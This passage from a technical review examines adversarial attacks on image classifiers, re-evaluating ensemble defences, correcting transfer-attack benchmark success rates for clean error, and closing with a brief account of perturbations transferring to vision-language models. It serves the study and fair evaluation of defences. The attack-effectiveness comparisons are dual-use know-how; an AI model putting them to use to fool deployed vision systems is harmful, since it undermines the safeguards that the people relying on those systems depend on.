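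The re-evaluation nevertheless found gradient masking in the original tests and concluded that the defence is not very robust to worst-case perturbations. The visible patterns had appeared at large perturbation budgets. An attack can follow a gradient in a sensible direction over a long distance even when the gradient is too irregular to help it find the nearest adversarial example within a small budget.

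An earlier defence, ME-Net (2019), also produced perturbations that people could interpret. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255 was 40.8 per cent, or 52.8 per cent with adversarial training. AutoAttack reduced these figures to 18.2 and 26.3 per cent.

Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. Tramèr and colleagues went further and argued that no automatic procedure can replace an attack designed for the specific defence. Later results on ensembles support that argument. "Ensemble everything everywhere" passed AutoAttack but failed under a later attack, and diversity training with eight members kept 10 points more accuracy under AutoAttack than under MORA.

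### Which gains survive?

Adversarially trained ensembles held up best. Yu and colleagues attacked DVERGE ensembles with adversarial training at ε = 0.03, three times the budget of their main tests, with averaged probabilities:

| Members | Clean images | Earlier test | AutoAttack | MORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83.8% | 45.1% | 42.7% | 42.7% |
| 5 | 86.1% | 42.6% | 40.9% | 40.8% |
| 8 | 86.7% | 40.8% | 39.4% | 39.4% |

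The two attacks work differently, but their results agree to within a tenth of a point, which suggests that these figures are close to the truth. Voting was again misleading, since a three-member ensemble appeared to retain 59.1 per cent, but MORA reduced that to 38.2.

Most of this robustness must come from the adversarial training, because DVERGE alone kept less than 11 per cent accuracy at this budget. Adding members lowered robust accuracy, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign that diversity and robustness can conflict. But the larger ensembles also classify more clean images correctly, so this looks like the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy that Yang and colleagues had already found when they combined DVERGE with adversarial training.

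An ensemble of five ResNets that relies on random noise, rather than on a penalty that separates its members' gradients, also kept most of its reported accuracy. AutoAttack lowered that accuracy from 51.5 to 45.6 per cent at a perturbation size of 8/255.

Gains against attacks built on outside surrogates should be judged separately from white-box robustness. These gains are all that Kariyappa and Qureshi claimed for diversity training. A successful white-box attack shows that harmful perturbations exist, but an attacker without the weights may not find them. MORA's success is therefore consistent with DVERGE's accuracy of more than 50 per cent against ordinary surrogates at ε = 0.03.

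DVERGE's accuracy was already much lower against surrogates trained with the same defence, and even those attackers didn't label their data with the victim's answers, which Mahmood and colleagues' attacker does. Yang and colleagues' 2020 work also predates most of the attacks that sample neighbouring images or combine dozens of surrogates. DVERGE's figures are therefore best read as upper limits on its accuracy against a transfer attacker today.

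## How well do transfer attacks work on current models?

The widest comparison of transfer attacks published since DVERGE is the benchmark Wang and colleagues released in February 2026. Its overall averages don't show how much success rates vary between the attacked networks. The same attack can fool one network on almost every image and another on fewer than half. Some of the higher success rates consist mostly of images the network would have misclassified without any attack.

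### Thirteen victims

The benchmark sorts more than a hundred attacks into six classes. Gradient-based attacks, such as MI-FGSM and GRA, change how the attacker computes or combines gradients. Input-transformation attacks alter the image before computing the gradient, and ensemble attacks use several surrogates. A fourth class replaces cross-entropy with another objective, often a measure of how much the perturbation disrupts the surrogate's internal layers. Model-related attacks modify the surrogate or the way gradients pass back through it. Generation-based attacks train a second network to produce the perturbations.

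Each attack perturbs the same 1,000 ImageNet-like photographs with a budget of 16/255. The surrogate is ResNet-50 unless the attack's design requires a different model. Four of the victim models are convolutional networks (ResNet-50 itself, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four are transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin).

The other five are defences. One is an adversarially trained network. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common answer. HGD and NRP pass the image through a network trained to remove adversarial perturbations. DiffPure adds noise to the image, then uses a diffusion model (a kind of image generator) to remove the noise and, ideally, the perturbation too.

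The benchmark is recent, but the newest undefended architectures it tests date from 2021 and the newest defence from 2022, so the results show how current attacks affect established models.

### From convolutional networks to transformers

These are the success rates on the seven undefended victims other than the surrogate:

| Attack | VGG-16 | MobileNet-v2 | Inception-v3 | Swin | Visformer | PiT | ViT |
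|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 36.5% | 33.6% | 17.7% | 15.7% | 14.4% | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 57.9% | 53.4% | 37.4% | 28.1% | 26.2% | 22.5% | 14.5% |
| GRA | 84.6% | 83.5% | 81.9% | 70.9% | 72.9% | 61.9% | 46.3% |
| MEF | 95.3% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 88.3% | 88.7% | 80.8% | 68.4% |
| OPS | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.7% | 96.3% | 97.1% | 95.3% | 90.6% |

All five attacks fooled every convolutional network more often than any transformer, and ViT was always the hardest to fool. The gap in success rate between VGG-16 and ViT was 43 percentage points for MI-FGSM but only 8 for OPS, so architecture seems to make little difference to newer attacks.

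Much of that narrowing occurs because no rate can exceed 100 per cent. A fairer comparison uses odds, the number of successes per failure. MI-FGSM succeeds 57.9 per cent of the time on VGG-16 and 14.5 per cent on ViT. Those rates give odds of 1.4 and 0.17, so its odds are 8.1 times as high on VGG-16. The same ratio is 6.4 for GRA, 9.4 for MEF and 8.5 for OPS. By this measure, the newer attacks have improved about equally against both networks.

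Some attacks work well against some models but transfer poorly to others. LTP, a generation-based attack, fooled VGG-16 on 99.8 per cent of images and Visformer on 98.4, but PiT on only 69.7 and ViT on 53.5.

The gap also reflects how fragile each victim is, whatever the surrogate. With ViT as the surrogate, ATT, a 2024 attack designed for transformers, fooled VGG-16 on 79.7 per cent of images and MobileNet-v2 on 76.4 per cent, compared with 68.3 per cent for PiT, which is itself a transformer. ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 were harder to fool, at 61.1 and 63.0 per cent. VGG-16 is therefore easy to fool with either a ViT or a ResNet-50 surrogate, so similar architecture can't fully explain its high rates with ResNet-50. This is consistent with Demontis and colleagues' analysis, in which the rise in the victim's loss depends on the length of its gradient as well as on the alignment.

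Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization*, also attacked convolutional networks from transformers, using four surrogates and a budget of 8/255. They report a notable drop in success when the victims were convolutional networks, but in their results success did not drop when Visformer was the surrogate. From Visformer, MI-FGSM averaged 25.9 per cent success on five other transformers and 27.6 per cent on four undefended convolutional networks. GNS-HFA, a stronger attack that rescales the surrogate's gradients and varies the fine detail of the image, averaged 59.0 and 67.3 per cent. Visformer has convolutional layers, which may explain why its perturbations transfer well to both families.

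Gao and colleagues designed an attack to isolate what transformers have in common. It strengthens the coarser patterns in an image, which transformers trained on the same data tend to rely on, and weakens gradients that seem specific to the surrogate. It beat GNS-HFA by an average of 7.2 per cent on transformers but only 2.3 per cent on convolutional networks. One would expect this difference if transformers share some directions with each other but not with convolutional networks.

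### How much of 40 per cent is the attack?

Against the adversarially trained network, the benchmark reports success rates of 40.0 per cent for FGSM, 39.7 for I-FGSM and 40.6 for MI-FGSM. These figures look odd at first because, if they measured the effect of the attacks, this defended network would be easier to fool than Inception-v3, and momentum would make almost no difference.

This is because Wang and colleagues count as a success every perturbed image that the victim misclassifies, including images it would have misclassified without the perturbation. They don't report the victims' errors on clean images, but for this network they cite Wong, Rice and Kolter's *Fast is better than free* (2020), which reports them for ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet against single FGSM steps from a random starting point. The network trained with a budget of 2/255 misclassified 39.1 per cent of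 clean images, and the one trained with 4/255 misclassified 44.6 per cent.

Wang and colleagues don't specify which of these networks they used. It was probably the first, because with the second, most attacks would have appeared to make the network more accurate. If so, its clean error of 39.1 per cent accounts for all but 1.5 points of MI-FGSM's 40.6 per cent. That difference could be due to chance, because the two papers used different images and a rate of 40 per cent measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

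To estimate the effect of the attack alone, write s for the published success rate and e for the clean error. If every image that the victim gets wrong without the attack stays wrong, the share of correctly classified images that the attack spoils is

(s − e) / (1 − e)

For MI-FGSM this is 1.5/60.9, or 2.5 per cent.

DiffPure needs a different treatment because its clean error in this test is unknown. An attack seldom makes a classifier more accurate, so the clean error is probably no higher than the 8.7 per cent that I-FGSM achieved. The last column of the following table therefore gives a range, from a clean error of 8.7 per cent to one of zero. (DRA is a model-related attack.)

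| Attack | Adversarially trained, published | Adversarially trained, corrected | DiffPure, published | DiffPure, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 40.0% | 1.5% | 15.8% | 8–16% |
| MI-FGSM | 40.6% | 2.5% | 13.3% | 5–13% |
| GRA | 49.7% | 17% | 41.3% | 36–41% |
| MEF | 47.6% | 14% | 44.3% | 39–44% |
| OPS | 60.9% | 36% | 88.9% | 88–89% |
| DRA | 70.8% | 52% | 75.3% | 73–75% |

After the correction, the adversarially trained network resists every attack in the table better than DiffPure does, although the published figures make DiffPure look three times as resistant to MI-FGSM. Only the corrected figures show how well perturbations transfer. The published figures are still useful for choosing a defense, because DiffPure makes fewer mistakes in total under MI-FGSM and GRA and is therefore the better choice for getting as many correct answers as possible under those attacks.

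The correction also shows that training can matter more than architecture. If the adversarially trained victim is the ResNet-50 described above, it has the same architecture as the surrogate, but MI-FGSM fooled it on only about one in forty of the images it had classified correctly. The attack fooled VGG-16 on more than half of all images.

The network is still vulnerable to perturbations well within the 16/255 budget, but the gradients of an ordinary ResNet-50 seldom lead to them. In *Fast is better than free*, a white-box attack with a budget of only 2/255 lowered the same network's accuracy from 60.9 to 43.4 per cent, causing errors on 29 per cent of the images it had classified correctly. MI-FGSM had eight times that budget and caused less than a tenth as many errors.

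DRA does best against this adversarially trained network, which may be because of how it prepares the surrogate. Before the attack, it retrains the surrogate so that its input gradients follow the directions in which real images of a class become more or less typical. Adversarial training makes a network rely less on fragile features, so a surrogate whose gradients follow the visible content of images should share more features with it. This explanation fits Ilyas and colleagues' account of features that come from the data, but the benchmark doesn't test it.

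Errors on clean images probably distort the randomised smoothing and NRP columns as well. Against randomised smoothing, I-FGSM scored 26.2 per cent and MI-FGSM 27.4, so most of both figures is presumably the defence's error on clean images. Against NRP, I-FGSM scored 42.3 per cent, more than against any undefended victim except the surrogate. Against HGD, by contrast, I-FGSM scored only 5.9 per cent, but GRA scored 73.6 and MEF 86.7, so HGD stops few attacks other than the weak ones.

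The label "adversarially trained" also covers networks with very different weaknesses. Gao and colleagues attacked three networks that had undergone ensemble adversarial training. With Visformer as the surrogate, MI-FGSM fooled them on 6.9 to 11.5 per cent of images, so their clean errors must be low. But GNS-HFA fooled them on 34.2 to 48.7 per cent, using half the budget the benchmark allows. A success rate against "an adversarially trained model" means little unless the paper also names the model and reports its clean error.

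### Weak baselines and unequal computation

Wang and colleagues found that many newer attacks do not beat older ones, and suggest that their designers compared them with weak baselines. Of the 21 gradient-based attacks in the benchmark that came after VMI-FGSM, ten have a lower average success rate than it does. One of these, AI-FGTM, has a lower average than even MI-FGSM. DEM, an early input-transformation attack, averages gradients over several resized copies of the image. Seven of the fifteen input-transformation attacks that came after it do worse.

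Some papers compared a new input-transformation attack only with gradient-based attacks. Transformations usually improve transfer more, so this comparison favours the new attack and doesn't show whether it improves on earlier transformations. The two kinds of attack can also be combined, so it is often more useful to test whether adding a new method to an existing one improves the results.

The benchmark is also unfair to attacks that need little computation, because it gives every untargeted attack ten steps, however many gradients each step needs. An attack that computes one gradient per step can perform worse than VMI-FGSM and still be the better choice for someone with little computing power. Wang and colleagues ask future papers to report how much computation their attacks use, but their own results don't include this.

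Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Unknown Disturbances via Inverse Gradient Sample* that GRA's average running time was about 14 times that of MI-FGSM, and PGN's was 26 times. *RobustBlack* (2024), a study of black-box attacks on well-defended models, follows a better practice by reporting how many times each attack calls a model per input.

A second source of unfairness is the choice of hyperparameters, the settings that an attack's designer fixes in advance. Researchers can easily try several settings on the victim model and keep the best, but a real transfer attacker can't, because that would require the queries that a transfer attack is meant to avoid. Dong and colleagues, for example, found their best decay factor by measuring success on other networks. Tuning a single setting this way probably gives little advantage if values near the best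 one work almost as well, but an attack with five or six settings can be fitted closely to a small group of victims. *RobustBlack* mostly kept the default values from published code, which avoids tuning on the victim but may handicap attacks whose defaults suit a different budget.

The same network name can refer to different weights. The current ResNet weights in torchvision, a widely used software library, were trained with stronger image alterations than the older ones and are more robust. Wang and colleagues recommend the new weights. The change affects both the surrogate and the victim, so results from papers that use the old weights aren't directly comparable with results from papers that use the new ones.

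### Budgets and damaged images

The usual budget of 16/255 is a convention, and some studies use smaller or larger ones. *RobustBlack* allows 4/255. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), a study of attacks in real computer-vision settings, allows 0.1 on ImageNet, or 25.5/255 on the usual 0-to-1 scale. Its researchers chose this value after trying several because they judged that people would not notice the change. Under the straight-line estimate, their perturbations raise the victim's loss about six times as much as those of *RobustBlack*, so the two studies' success rates are not directly comparable.

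Perturbations with the same budget can differ in how visible they are. One attack may change nearly every pixel by the full amount, while another barely changes many of them. Smooth patterns and fine noise of the same size also look different.

Most experiments pass the perturbed image to the victim model as floating-point numbers. An attacker would usually have to save the image as a file first, and ordinary image files store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend saving the images in a standard format before testing them. Rounding changes each value by at most 0.5, but JPEG compression also discards fine detail, which may include part of the perturbation.

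Zhang and colleagues measured attack success rates after JPEG compression and other disturbances. On ViT, the rate after compression was 17.2 per cent for PGD, 79.6 for MI-FGSM, 85.4 for GRA and 70.9 for PGN. PGN also scored below MI-FGSM on VGG-19 and ResNet-34. In the 2026 benchmark, where only the defences processed the images, PGN's average is 32 points above MI-FGSM's. The two tests differ in other ways, but an attack's rank evidently depends on how the image is processed before classification.

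### What an informative test would report

*SoK* (2024), a review of what different attacks assume the attacker knows, found that none of the transfer attacks it studied had been tested on defended models, so it could not tell whether their high success rates would hold there. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, had already described a similar gap, observing that for every ten papers that propose a defence, only one re-evaluates earlier defences. It also asks papers to report every attack used and its hyperparameters, especially the number of iterations.

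Many transfer papers omit each victim's clean error, which is the most important number missing from them. Researchers can instead test only on images that every victim classifies correctly, as Dong and colleagues did. This removes clean errors from the success rate, but it also discards the images that are harder to classify. With the adversarially trained network among the victims, it would discard about two fifths of the set, and the remaining images are probably harder to attack successfully.

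A fair comparison of attacks would also give each the same number of gradient computations. MI-FGSM could use its extra computations on several surrogates or on neighbouring points, so that a new method is compared with the best simple use of the same resources. Researchers would choose the hyperparameters on one group of victim models and report results on another that includes different architectures and defences. Testing at several perturbation limits, such as 4, 8 and 16 pixel levels, would show whether an attack's advantage depends on changes that people can see.

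Finally, success rates need an estimate of their uncertainty. With 1,000 images, a rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of 1.6 points, so a one-point lead on one victim may be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues' success rates for VGG-19 are all multiples of 1/48, which suggests that they used only 48 images. The standard error would then be about 7 points, so many of the differences between attacks could also be due to chance.

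### Commercial and multimodal systems

Success rates on published classifiers don't carry over directly to closed commercial systems. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2025) tests 23 attacks on eleven defences, including Google Cloud Vision, but a company can change such a service at any time, so any result applies only to the version tested. The earlier results on Clarifai's and Google's services, from 2016 and 2020, are out of date. For multimodal models, which handle both images and text, Wang and colleagues review studies in which perturbations transferred to vision-language models that the attacker had not seen. They attribute this to similarities in how these models represent images and text, and they find that the methods that work differ considerably from those for classifiers. Multimodal models trained on similar data therefore also seem to share weaknesses, but the rankings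 and percentages from ImageNet do not apply to them. These models answer in free text rather than picking a class from a fixed list, so an attack's measured success rate also depends on the question and on how researchers judge the answer.
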